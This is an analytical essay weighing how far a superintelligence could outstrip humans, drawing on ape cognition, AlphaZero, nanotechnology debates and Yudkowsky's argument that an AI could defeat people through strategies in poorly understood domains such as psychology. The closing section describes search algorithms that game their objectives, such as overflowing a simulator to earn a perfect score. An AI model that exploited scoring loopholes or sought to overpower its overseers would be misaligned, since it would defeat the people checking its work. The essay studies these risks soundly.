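The psychologist David Premack objected, in Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*, that each of an animal's abilities serves one goal, whereas people can apply theirs to many. A test that scores skills one at a time could miss this. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 monkeys, which did about as well as the apes despite having much smaller brains. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds whose brains weigh about 15 grams. If ravens match apes on these tasks, and apes match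 children on half of them, the tasks probably do not measure whatever lets humans do physics. The children were also still young, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Human adults would do much better than either, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of schooling from those of a maturing brain.

Even if culture explains most of human achievement, something about human brains made that culture possible, since no chimpanzee has learned algebra, even from humans. In Muthukrishna and Henrich's own computer model, culture is more likely to take off in a species whose members are already good at learning by themselves. The comparison with apes therefore shows that a moderate difference between minds can eventually lead to an enormous difference in power. But this took hundreds of thousands of years and has happened only once, so nobody can tell whether a further increase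 in intelligence would have a similar effect. An AI system that learns from human writing would not have to wait for culture to accumulate, but unlike the chimpanzees, its human rivals would have the same culture.

The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* argues against ranking apes, humans and machines on one scale. It notes that a squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person can do. It concludes that minds differ in many ways, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the gap between apes and humans to machines. But it doesn't rule out superintelligence, because a system that beats the best people at nearly every task is ahead however anyone weighs the tasks.

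### A modern army against one of 1825

An army of 1825 would have no chance against a modern one. Soldiers in 1825 carried muskets that rarely hit a man more than 100 metres away, and their field guns were effective to about a kilometre. A modern howitzer can hit targets more than 20 kilometres away, and its crew can use a drone to find them.

Two centuries is far too short for evolution to have changed the human brain much. Comparing the weapons of 1825 with today's therefore shows what knowledge and industry can do when inborn intelligence stays the same, but not what more intelligence would add. It also shows that the weapons of 1825 could still be improved a great deal.

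A more useful thought experiment is to imagine giving the generals of 1825 a modern library but no modern equipment. Some of the knowledge would help them almost at once. In 1849 the French officer Claude-Étienne Minié introduced a bullet with a hollow base that expands to grip the grooves of a rifle barrel. Soldiers could then load a rifle about as fast as a musket and hit targets several times as far away. Armies already had the lead and the rifles in 1825. To reduce disease, they could also have dug better drains and kept sewage out of drinking water. Disease caused about three-quarters of British deaths in the Crimean War of 1853–56.

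A superintelligence in 1825 might have thought of the bullet and the drains without the library. But, as with powered flight in 1800, thinking could not have supplied the metals and machine tools needed for a jet aircraft. Even with complete instructions, decades of work would have remained.

The less advanced side in a contest between eras can also catch up by learning to make newer technology or buying it. In 1896 an Ethiopian army defeated the Italians at Adwa, partly with modern rifles and artillery that Emperor Menelik II had acquired from Europeans. Chimpanzees can't catch up this way, because they couldn't operate a rifle factory even if they had one. So it matters whether people facing a superintelligence would be more like the officers of 1825 or the chimpanzees.

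### Exceptional people

The 2025 post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* argues that if human brains can do what a few people have already done, a machine could do far stranger things. The post cites Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken and identified Indonesia from a picture of blue sky. It also cites the drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who ran his business from prison, and Stephen Wiltshire, who spent twenty minutes in a helicopter and then drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet with the right number of windows. Its other examples are the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who has played ten people at once while blindfolded, and the FBI negotiator Chris Voss, who persuaded two armed bank robbers over the telephone to surrender.

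Commenters pointed out that intelligence explains little of these feats. The Rainbolt video shows only his best guesses, he credits deliberate practice, and dozens of players are better. AI systems built for the game have also beaten him for years. Guzmán's brother ran the cartel while associates carried suitcases of cash into the prison to bribe the staff. Blindfold chess uses the same skill of looking ahead as ordinary chess, and strong players who try it often find it easier than they expected. Surrounded bank robbers usually have good reasons to surrender, and Voss may only have helped them see that.

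One commenter offered a better example of persuasion. The tsar's government locked up the Russian revolutionary Sergey Nechayev in a fortress. He had no fortune to bribe his guards with, but he won them over by talking to them and used them to contact revolutionaries outside. This took years, however, and he died in the fortress in 1882.

Examples drawn from the most astonishing people alive are also bound to be astonishing. Among eight billion people, about 8,000 have any given one-in-a-million talent. The post is right that our sense of what is impossible is unreliable. That is a good answer to anyone who rejects a prediction merely because it sounds like magic, but it isn't evidence for any particular prediction.

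Most of these abilities also confer little power. Another commenter wrote that anyone can match two of them with a camera and a chess program, but wouldn't gain much by it. Defenders of the post replied that a machine could have every such skill at once and run many copies of itself. No human example supports this, because the five feats belong to five different specialists. Better evidence is that current AI models already have expert knowledge in more fields than any person.

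### Thoughts that no human could think

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people could never be to a superintelligence what chimpanzees are to people. He starts from the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. According to Deutsch, the laws of physics allow such a computer to simulate any physical object, including any brain or thinking machine. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program. He concludes that no machine can do a kind of thinking that people can't, and that better tools can remove human limits of speed and memory.

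In practice, "enough time" can be very long. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common rough estimate, a person working through them at one per second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of thought. The Technium likewise objects that universality holds only for a computer with unlimited time and memory.

A person who carried out the steps also might not understand the thought. Deutsch replies that understanding means guessing explanations and criticising them, and that nothing limits which explanations people can guess. The theory of computation does not prove this, because it shows only that a human can run any program by hand, which leaves open whether they can understand the result.

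In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to an understanding of that property. Monkeys are closed to the idea of an electron, and McGinn argues that humans are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness. We learn about consciousness through introspection and about the brain by studying its tissue, and he thinks neither method can give us the concept that would connect them. The evidence for this is mostly that philosophers have failed so far, but we would also expect them to have failed if the problem were merely very hard.

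*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) gives more general reasons for thinking that humans are limited. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, cannot conceive of asking a question, and there may be ideas as basic as the question that humans cannot conceive of. Brains also use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given us little more ability than we needed to survive on the savannah.

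Wolpert, a physicist, also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude, that humans probably cannot fully understand physical reality because no other species can. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if all n cases so far have had some property, the next will have it with probability (n+1)/(n+2), which is almost 1 for a billion species. However, the same calculation would have shown that humans almost certainly could not build a telescope. The rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, and humans differ from other species in having language and mathematics, the abilities in question.

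Wolpert argues that all human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols. He finds it suspicious that reality should happen to fit the same form as everyday conversation. Perhaps only part of reality fits, and we see only that part. A superintelligence running on ordinary computers would share any such limit, because they also work entirely with finite strings of symbols, and a machine would need some unknown physics to escape it.

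Whether a superintelligence could have thoughts that humans could never understand remains an open question, but for most practical purposes the answer may not matter. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours would do a century of thinking in about five weeks. People can keep only about seven items in mind at once, and a machine that could keep a million might see connections that we would miss, even if each one were simple. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any flat map. A mathematician can understand the method, but checking all the cases by hand would be hopeless. Being able to understand an opponent's plan eventually would be little help if working it out took you ten thousand years.

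### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

If humans can understand any explanation, they should be able to learn some of what a superhuman system has discovered. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became far better at chess than any person by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that might correspond to ideas about how to play. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI system could learn it from examples.

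Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these ideas. After studying AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, they tried a new set. All four improved, their scores rising from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. All were current or former world champions, according to the journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

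The study was small, with each player seeing only 36 or 48 puzzles over the three stages. The scores are consistent with tests of 12 puzzles for three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the players gained five, three, two and one puzzles. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, the chance of all four improving would have been one in sixteen. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues call it preliminary, but it is reasonable evidence that the best human players had not reached the limit of what people can understand about chess.

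The experiment does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers kept only ideas that were easy enough to teach to another machine. Even after the lessons, no player solved more than 58 per cent of the puzzles. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level and found signs that much of what such systems learn does not match human ideas. The program's early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65 per cent. People do not yet have names for what the deeper layers represent, but they might still be able to learn it, as they once learned about controlling the centre.

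Some knowledge may have no explanation short enough to teach. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, and one forced win takes more than 500 moves. Grandmasters can see that the moves work, but cannot explain the purpose of most of them. Perhaps the only explanation is the calculation itself, as with processes that the physicist Stephen Wolfram calls computationally irreducible. If so, a superintelligence could play the moves and win, but would understand them no better than we do.

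### One scientist or all of science

Arguments that cite Einstein compare a superintelligence with the best individual scientist. If the cultural account of human success is even half right, that standard is too low. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018, and they have instruments and centuries of records that no single scientist could replace.

A superintelligence that outdid every individual scientist might change less than it seems, because several people often reach the same discovery at about the same time. Henrich and Muthukrishna give calculus, the telephone and natural selection as examples. If Isaac Newton had never lived, Europe would still have had calculus from Gottfried Leibniz. A superintelligence makes a difference only where it finds something that people would otherwise have missed or found much later. General relativity may be something people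 would have found much later without Einstein, since few were looking for it in 1915.

*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that large leaps usually come from luck and from combining existing ideas, and seldom from careful reasoning about causes. This may reflect the limits of human reasoners more than the nature of discovery, since a better reasoner might make more leaps by reasoning. A single mind with a whole library in its memory should also be good at combining ideas.

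In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported that blood flows poorly in people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb in the cold. Almost nobody had connected the two findings, because different specialists read the two sets of papers. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial three years later found that it helped some patients. Nobody knows how many such connections remain unnoticed, but a system that had read everything could look for them all, and doctors would then have to test the promising ones.

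A superintelligence could also be a community itself. Wolpert expects superhuman intelligence to come from networks of AI systems rather than from one giant mind. One commenter on the "magic" post compared AI with corporations and states, which already do things that no individual could, and another replied that organisations cannot copy their best employee or run faster than people. A million copies of a good researcher, each ten times as fast as a person, would do as much thinking as ten million people, roughly doubling the labour available to science. Multiplying that labour a thousandfold would take about 900 million such copies, unless each also thought better than a human researcher.

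Copies of a superintelligence could pass on what they learned without error, which Muthukrishna and Henrich consider crucial for culture to build up. But according to their theory, communities also innovate faster when their members think differently, and identical copies would tend to make the same mistakes. Too much contact can also do harm, because everyone may settle on the first good solution and stop exploring others. Henrich and Muthukrishna's example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 but almost disappeared for a century after Henry Ford's Model T beat it on price and range. A superintelligence could guard against this by keeping some groups of copies apart and giving them different things to learn, which would be much easier with copies than with people.

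## Evidence from living things and from calculated designs

The machinery inside living cells suggests that human engineers have not come close to what physics allows, so a better mind may have much left to build. Physicists can also calculate how a machine would behave before anyone can build it.

### Living cells as existence proofs

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe some of the machinery inside cells. A flow of protons turns the protein ATP synthase much as a river turns a water wheel. Another protein, kinesin, walks along fibres in nerve cells at up to 200 steps a second, hauling cargo. A whole alga is a microscopic factory that runs on sunlight and can copy itself in less than a day, so such factories are possible.

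The argument relies most on the ribosome, which links amino acids into a protein in the order a strand of RNA specifies. Porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria all use essentially the same machine. Some proteins help make other materials, such as bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an engineer who understood proteins well enough could use ribosomes to make things no organism makes, including better tools than ribosomes.

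Some argue that nature is a lower bound on what is possible, because evolution is a poor designer. The nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx runs down the neck, loops around the main artery near the heart and climbs back up, a detour of about 4.5 metres. In ancestral fish, the matching nerve ran straight from the brain to the gills. As necks grew longer, the nerve stretched with them, and a shorter route would have needed several mutations at once, none of them useful alone. If a design needs five genes and each occurs in a tenth of the population, only one animal in 100,000 has all five, so natural selection can hardly favour the combination.

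Selection is also slow compared with a human engineer, who can redraw a bad design in an afternoon. A mutation that raises reproduction by a fraction s takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of N. With a 3 per cent advantage and 100,000 animals, that takes about 768 generations, and the mutation has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all. For a population of a million, the supplement gives 2,763 generations, but its own formula gives 921.

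This is a good argument that better designs exist, but each example proves only that the thing itself is possible. An alga makes more algae rather than any product someone might want. A ribosome can build any sequence of amino acids, but most sequences do nothing useful, and finding one that does a particular job is hard even now that AI systems can predict the shapes of many proteins.

People easily infer too much from living things. In the discussion of the forum post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, one commenter argued that animals which multiply within days on cheap food show that an industry of remote-controlled biological robots is feasible. Another replied that such an industry would require much more than these animals demonstrate. Real fruit flies don't follow commands, and nobody has seen millions of them merge into a larger machine without overheating. Every cell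 in nature also comes from an earlier cell, so the existence of cells is not evidence of a short route from laboratory chemistry to a cell.

### How close cells are to physical limits

Yudkowsky and Soares write that organisms are nowhere near the theoretical limits of material strength or energy efficiency. They are right about strength. The forces that fold a protein are at least ten times, and perhaps thousands of times, weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that loosely held molecules evolve more easily because a random change often produces a slightly different molecule that still works. However, weak forces also let proteins change shape, which many must do to function, so a much stiffer protein could be stronger but no longer work.

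Their claim about energy is less secure, because some of a cell's machinery already works close to thermodynamic limits. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. Choosing one amino acid out of twenty takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, so the minimum is about 1.3×10⁻²⁰ joules. A ribosome uses roughly 3.3×10⁻¹⁹ joules per amino acid, only about 25 times the minimum. Christopher Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues made this comparison in 2017 and found that the best supercomputers did worse by several orders of magnitude. A footnote in the supplement itself calls ATP synthase and the two other rotating machines in cells "incredibly thermodynamically efficient", which is hard to reconcile with the general claim.

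Cells do much worse at other jobs. Most crops store no more than a few per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, while ordinary solar panels turn more than 20 per cent into electricity (though turning that electricity into fuel would lose some of the energy). A designer could therefore probably beat cells by a wide margin on strength, speed and choice of materials, but could save much less of the energy needed for each step of copying information.

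### Feynman's speck of dust

The physicist Richard Feynman used cells as evidence in a December 1959 lecture, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960). He wanted to know how small a space could hold all the books in the world. He guessed that there were 24 million different books, assumed each was as long as a volume of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and allowed six or seven bits per letter, which came to about 10¹⁵ bits.

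Feynman then imagined storing each bit in a cube of 5×5×5 atoms, which he rounded to 100, so that a few wandering atoms would not destroy the information. All the books would need 10¹⁷ atoms. A cube of that many atoms is about 460,000 atoms wide. At a quarter of a nanometre per atom, that is 0.12 millimetres, about the size of the smallest speck of dust the eye can see. He knew the estimate was safe because DNA uses only about 50 atoms per bit.

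Storage has come much closer to the density he described but has not reached it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare his speck with a two-terabyte microSD card, which holds 17.6 trillion bits, or one fifty-seventh of his total. They put the card's storage element at 0.6 millimetres on each side and conclude that engineers have come within three orders of magnitude of his figure. By their numbers, the gap is a factor of about 6,000, which is closer to four orders of magnitude.

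Even that is probably too generous. Flash memory holds roughly 25 billion bits per square millimetre in a layer about a hundredth of a millimetre thick, so the card's data must fill several cubic millimetres. On that basis, engineers still use about 20 million atoms per bit and store data about 200,000 times less densely than Feynman's figure. DNA comes much closer to his density. At the 215 petabytes per gram that *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* cites, all of Feynman's books would fit in about 0.6 milligrams. In 2016 physicists in Delft stored a kilobyte by moving single chlorine atoms around on copper, and used the atoms to write out part of Feynman's lecture.

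Feynman's calculation was still a success. Nobody has found a law of physics that rules out his density, and a card the size of a fingernail now holds millions of times as much data as the largest computers of the 1950s. He was less accurate about dates. He imagined telling a Caltech librarian that in ten years her 120,000 volumes would fit on one library card. By his figures, those volumes contain about 0.6 terabytes, and memory cards of that capacity went on sale in 2019, sixty years after the lecture.

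Feynman also had trouble foreseeing how miniaturization would happen. He suggested building a pair of mechanical hands at a quarter of normal size, using them to build hands a quarter of that size, and so on. Chipmakers instead printed patterns with light and deposited thin layers of material, which was closer to other ideas he mentioned more briefly. He offered two prizes of $1,000 and expected both to be won soon. An engineer using ordinary tools won the prize for a tiny motor within a year, but nobody won the prize for shrinking a page of text 25,000 times until 1985.

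### Exploratory engineering

The engineer Eric Drexler turned this kind of calculation into a method, which he calls exploratory engineering. Its subject is "the timeless implications of known physical law", in a passage that Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias. Drexler's model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the theory of space rockets early in the twentieth century. A rocket's gain in speed equals its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its full weight to its empty weight. To gain the 9.4 kilometres per second needed to reach orbit, with exhaust at 4.4 kilometres per second, a rocket must weigh about 8.5 times as much full as empty. Tsiolkovsky could know that this was difficult but not absurd decades before anyone built such a rocket.

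Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) applies the method to factories that would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions. He calculated that one small device could perform more than a million of these operations a second and that a factory could make a one-kilogram object in under three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5×10²⁵ atoms, so if each operation added one atom, the factory would need about five million billion devices working at once. The proposal therefore depends on factories that can build more factories.

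In *Nanosystems*, Drexler set himself a stricter standard of proof than in his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986). According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), *Engines of Creation* tried to estimate the boundary of what is possible, whereas *Nanosystems* argued more cautiously for a smaller range of machines. Drexler had to show that a design would work if somebody had one, but not that it was the best design or how to make the first copy.

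This let Drexler choose designs because they were easy to analyse. His 1992 computer design uses sliding diamond rods because he could calculate their behaviour more confidently than that of tiny electronic circuits. In 1996, he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a less cautious design and estimated that it would give off one ten-thousandth as much heat per operation. Drexler's sketch of a manipulator arm needed millions of atoms, but a later design needed only 2,596. If the cautious designs would work, better ones probably would too.

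Robert Freitas's 1998 design for an artificial red blood cell shows how large the safety margins can be. It is a diamond or sapphire sphere one thousandth of a millimetre across that stores oxygen at 1,000 atmospheres, or about 10⁸ pascals. The stress in a thin spherical wall is Pr/2t, where P is the pressure, r the radius and t the thickness. With a radius of 500 nanometres and, for illustration, a wall 50 nanometres thick, the stress is 5×10⁸ pascals. Drexler expected flawless materials of this kind to bear at least 5×10¹⁰ pascals, a hundred times as much. Freitas concluded that such spheres could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red blood cells.

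A margin like this protects against errors in the numbers, but not against something the designer left out. Freitas assumed the body would tolerate the spheres because it tolerates diamond-like coatings on some medical devices. A stronger wall wouldn't help if the immune system attacked them.

An assumption can also be cautious for one question but not for another. *Nanosystems* assumes that a single radiation hit disables a machine, which makes it harder to show that the machine would work. Freitas later adopted the same assumption when he estimated how fast self-copying machines could multiply. He gave the machines heavy shielding and treated his result as an upper limit. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that machines that survive a hit need less shielding and can copy themselves faster, so his result was not an upper limit.

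Expert reviews did not settle whether the designs in *Nanosystems* would work. According to a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a US National Academy of Sciences report found no specific errors in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of the proposed factories. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence for them in the scientific literature. Both bodies gave the subject only a few pages.

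### The objections of Smalley and Jones

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued that Drexler's machines could not work. He wrote in 2001 that a machine that placed atoms one at a time would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that there is no room for them. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

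In the exchange that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules precisely without such fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together, and the bonds within each molecule would hold its atoms in place. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work only in water and so cannot make steel, copper or silicon crystals. Drexler took the cell as evidence that molecular machines could build things precisely, while Smalley took it as evidence of what such machines need.

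Smalley's claim about water was too strong. In the 1980s Alexander Klibanov and colleagues had shown that some enzymes work in organic solvents with hardly any water. In a 2004 letter, which the Foresight Institute reproduced in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim.

Smalley made his better objection in his last letter. He agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules together and make them react, but thought it would usually be the wrong reaction. He expected very few reactions to work reliably this way. Drexler had answered that controlling molecules' positions prevents most unwanted encounters. Neither could prove his case on paper, because the answer depends on how particular molecules behave.

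The physicist Richard Jones took a more moderate position in the mid-2000s, in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He accepted that cells prove sophisticated molecular machines are possible and found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems*, but he thought Drexler's small gears and bearings were poorly suited to the physics at that scale. Surfaces that small stick together strongly, and the surrounding molecules jostle every part (Brownian motion). Cells exploit both effects, but rigid machinery has to resist them, which is especially hard outside a cold vacuum.

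Jones also complained that many vital components in *Nanosystems* were "black boxes" and that nobody had a convincing path from existing tools to the finished factory. Drexler wanted to start with soft biological molecules and move gradually to harder materials, while Freitas and Merkle wanted to start directly with diamond. An advocacy group had said that a working fabricator was plausible within a decade. Jones thought this highly implausible, and no one built one in that time.

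### What laboratories have achieved

In 1990 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name by sliding 35 xenon atoms across a metal surface. Those atoms were held to the surface only weakly, unlike the atoms within a solid. By 2003 a Japanese team could pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back using mechanical force alone. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) counts this work among the most important experiments in the field.

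titotal (2023) found much worse progress with diamond in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. Freitas and Merkle led a collaboration that began in the early 2000s and published almost nothing but theory. One of its papers simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Four times out of five, the tool took the pair with it when it pulled away, although a later paper predicted that the tool would succeed every time. The collaboration's only experimental team, under the physicist Philip Moriarty, spent ten months on diamond, obtained a few blurred images and switched to silicon. The original plan was to assemble complex structures, many at a time, by 2023. titotal guessed that the full technology was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all.

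Results have since come faster. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) described a way to remove single hydrogen atoms at chosen positions. A few months later, researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, including Freitas and Merkle, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They arranged nine pairs in an X, and made chains of four carbon atoms by adding second pairs to the first. Building two such chains side by side takes four steps, which worked 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent of the time, so the whole sequence should succeed about 70 per cent of the time.

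At the same company, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* that a redesigned tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, and that they removed about ten atoms in sequence. All of this took place in a vacuum, at −196°C or colder.

These experiments count against Smalley's general claim, because machines pushed molecules together without water or enzymes and usually produced the intended reaction. But they give him some support, because the high success rate depended on preparing the surface as well as on accurate positioning. On bare silicon, the tool that Cowie and colleagues used left carbon behind only 54 per cent of the time. The list of reliable reactions is also still short. titotal remarked that placing one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, but within three years researchers had done it, though on silicon rather than diamond.

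A success rate of 93 per cent is still far too low for building a machine. One of Drexler's gears has about 3,500 atoms. If a builder placed them in pairs with that success rate and never corrected a mistake, the chance of getting all 1,750 steps right would be less than one in 10⁵⁰. An even chance would require an error rate of about one in 2,500 steps, roughly that of ribosomes. Corrections would help a great deal, and Blue and colleagues have already removed some stray atoms that an earlier step left behind. Rintamaki lists five milestones: a mechanically driven reaction, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, a machine that assembles others, and an object large enough to see. In the latest work, researchers have passed the first and are starting on the second.

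### From a possible machine to a real one

Living cells and conservative calculations are strong evidence that much better small machines are physically possible. They do not show that we could build such machines starting from present tools, how long that would take or how many trials it would need. Evolution needed billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, but we can infer little from that about what an intelligent designer would need. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler himself said in 2015 that he did not expect mature factories within ten years, although a well-organised effort might achieve them.

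This leaves much room for disagreement. In an exchange below titotal's review, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 95 per cent chance that a self-copying factory far more capable than living things is physically possible. titotal was at least as confident that something more impressive than bacteria is possible, but gave a factory made of diamond-like materials no more than a 10 per cent chance of being possible, while Kokotajlo gave it 80 per cent. Both thought that a galaxy full of superintelligences could build whatever was possible in a million years.

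They disagreed about whether a million superintelligences could do it in only a few years. Kokotajlo argued that the answer depends on how much insight, computing and experiment the task requires, and that nobody knows any of the three to within several orders of magnitude. Since such a group could supply far more of each than human researchers have, he put its chances at about 50 per cent. titotal expected it to fail, because it would have to work at the pace of human laboratories or spend years building automated ones. Kokotajlo admitted he had made his number up, and suspected that titotal had done the same.

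## Domains that humans only partly understand

Kokotajlo and titotal argued about carbon-based machines, whose chemistry follows known physical laws. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence's most surprising moves would come in the domains whose rules people know least, such as biology and psychology. There is good evidence that such domains hold surprises and that a search can find them. There is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence could find large, dependable effects without many trials. Researchers have carefully measured effects in political persuasion, and so far those effects are moderate and come from familiar methods.

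### The air conditioner in the thirteenth century

Yudkowsky made the argument before the book, in *AGI ruin* (2022), where he imagined showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could follow every pipe and still not see why the air came out cold, because the design uses facts about vapours that nobody then knew. Squeezing a vapour heats it. The vapour turns to liquid once it has lost that heat outdoors, and the liquid becomes very cold when it evaporates indoors at low pressure.

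Yudkowsky calls this "magic", meaning a strategy that people would not understand even if they saw it in full. He thinks brains are also vulnerable to such strategies, and cites optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis and mania. In the version of the essay that MIRI hosts, he writes that anyone fighting a superintelligence in a domain as complicated as human minds should expect to lose to magic.

Finding a regularity and using it reliably need different evidence, so the argument from human ignorance has four premises:

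1. Partly understood domains contain unknown regularities.
2. Some of these would have large effects.
3. A superintelligence could find them with the data and trials available to it.
4. It could then use them reliably enough to base a plan on them.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Nielsen points out that biologists keep discovering entire systems in the human body. As recently as 2015, two teams reported lymphatic vessels in the membranes around the brains of mice, where textbooks had said there were none.

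The second premise is less obvious, because a regularity can be real but useless. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues that most things in the world affect most other things, so a chess player can win by annoying the opponent, bribing the referee or sabotaging the cameras. But it acknowledges that a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon in a way that nobody could use. If a 100-gram pebble landed ten metres nearer the Moon and its extra pull acted in the same direction for a century, the Moon would move by about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, less than a hundredth of the width of a proton.

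The mind has some regularities that give people power and some that don't. In 1965 the psychologist Celeste McCollough found that looking at coloured stripes for a few minutes can make black-and-white stripes look tinted for days. Nobody had predicted this, and it hasn't given anyone any power. But in December 1997 an episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon* flashed red and blue about twelve times a second, and nearly 700 viewers, most of them children, went to hospital. A pattern on a screen can have a drastic effect on a brain, though only a small minority of people react this way.

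People draw two conclusions from the argument. The Alignment Forum page *Rich domain* draws the cautious one. It calls a domain rich if people cannot search it for all the best strategies and do not know its mechanics well enough to prove that some outcome is unattainable. Tic-tac-toe is not rich on paper but becomes rich when played against a live opponent. Nobody can rule out a surprising defeat in a rich domain, and that may be all someone designing safeguards needs to know.

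Yudkowsky's conclusion, that people should expect to be defeated, is much stronger than the cautious one. Arbital's position falls between the two. It gives a probability of at least one in three, without deriving the figure, that people could not foresee the strategies available to a superintelligence given almost any way of acting on the world. Ignorance of a domain is enough to support the cautious conclusion, but Yudkowsky's also needs evidence for the third and fourth premises.

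### What search has found without understanding

The most famous evidence for the third premise comes from an experiment described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000. He used a genetic algorithm to design it on a ten-by-ten-cell corner of a chip that software can rewire. A genetic algorithm starts with random designs, keeps the ones that score best, and mixes and mutates them to produce the next generation.

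The task looked very hard for so few parts because Thompson provided no clock and each cell reacted within a few billionths of a second, while a single cycle of the tones lasted tens of thousands of times as long. Each design received ten half-second bursts of tone and was scored on how well its output distinguished the tones. After 5,000 generations of 50 designs, the algorithm had produced a circuit that distinguished them perfectly.

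Only about a third of the hundred cells mattered. A few of those had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. They presumably affected their neighbours through the power supply or stray electromagnetic fields. Engineers normally treat such cells as simple switches and ignore these effects. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much of the circuit, but could not find what in it kept track of how long each pulse had lasted.

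Layzell and Jon Bird reported an even stranger case, the one *Rich domain* mentions, in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They set a similar algorithm to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal of its own. One design instead used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up a signal from a nearby computer, which it then amplified.

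Joel Lehman and colleagues collected many more cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). Researchers asked one algorithm to make a six-legged robot walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible. It flipped the robot over and made it walk on its elbows, so its feet never touched the ground. A program for playing a kind of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board won by choosing squares so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. Another algorithm was supposed to bring a landing aircraft gently to a stop. It applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score.

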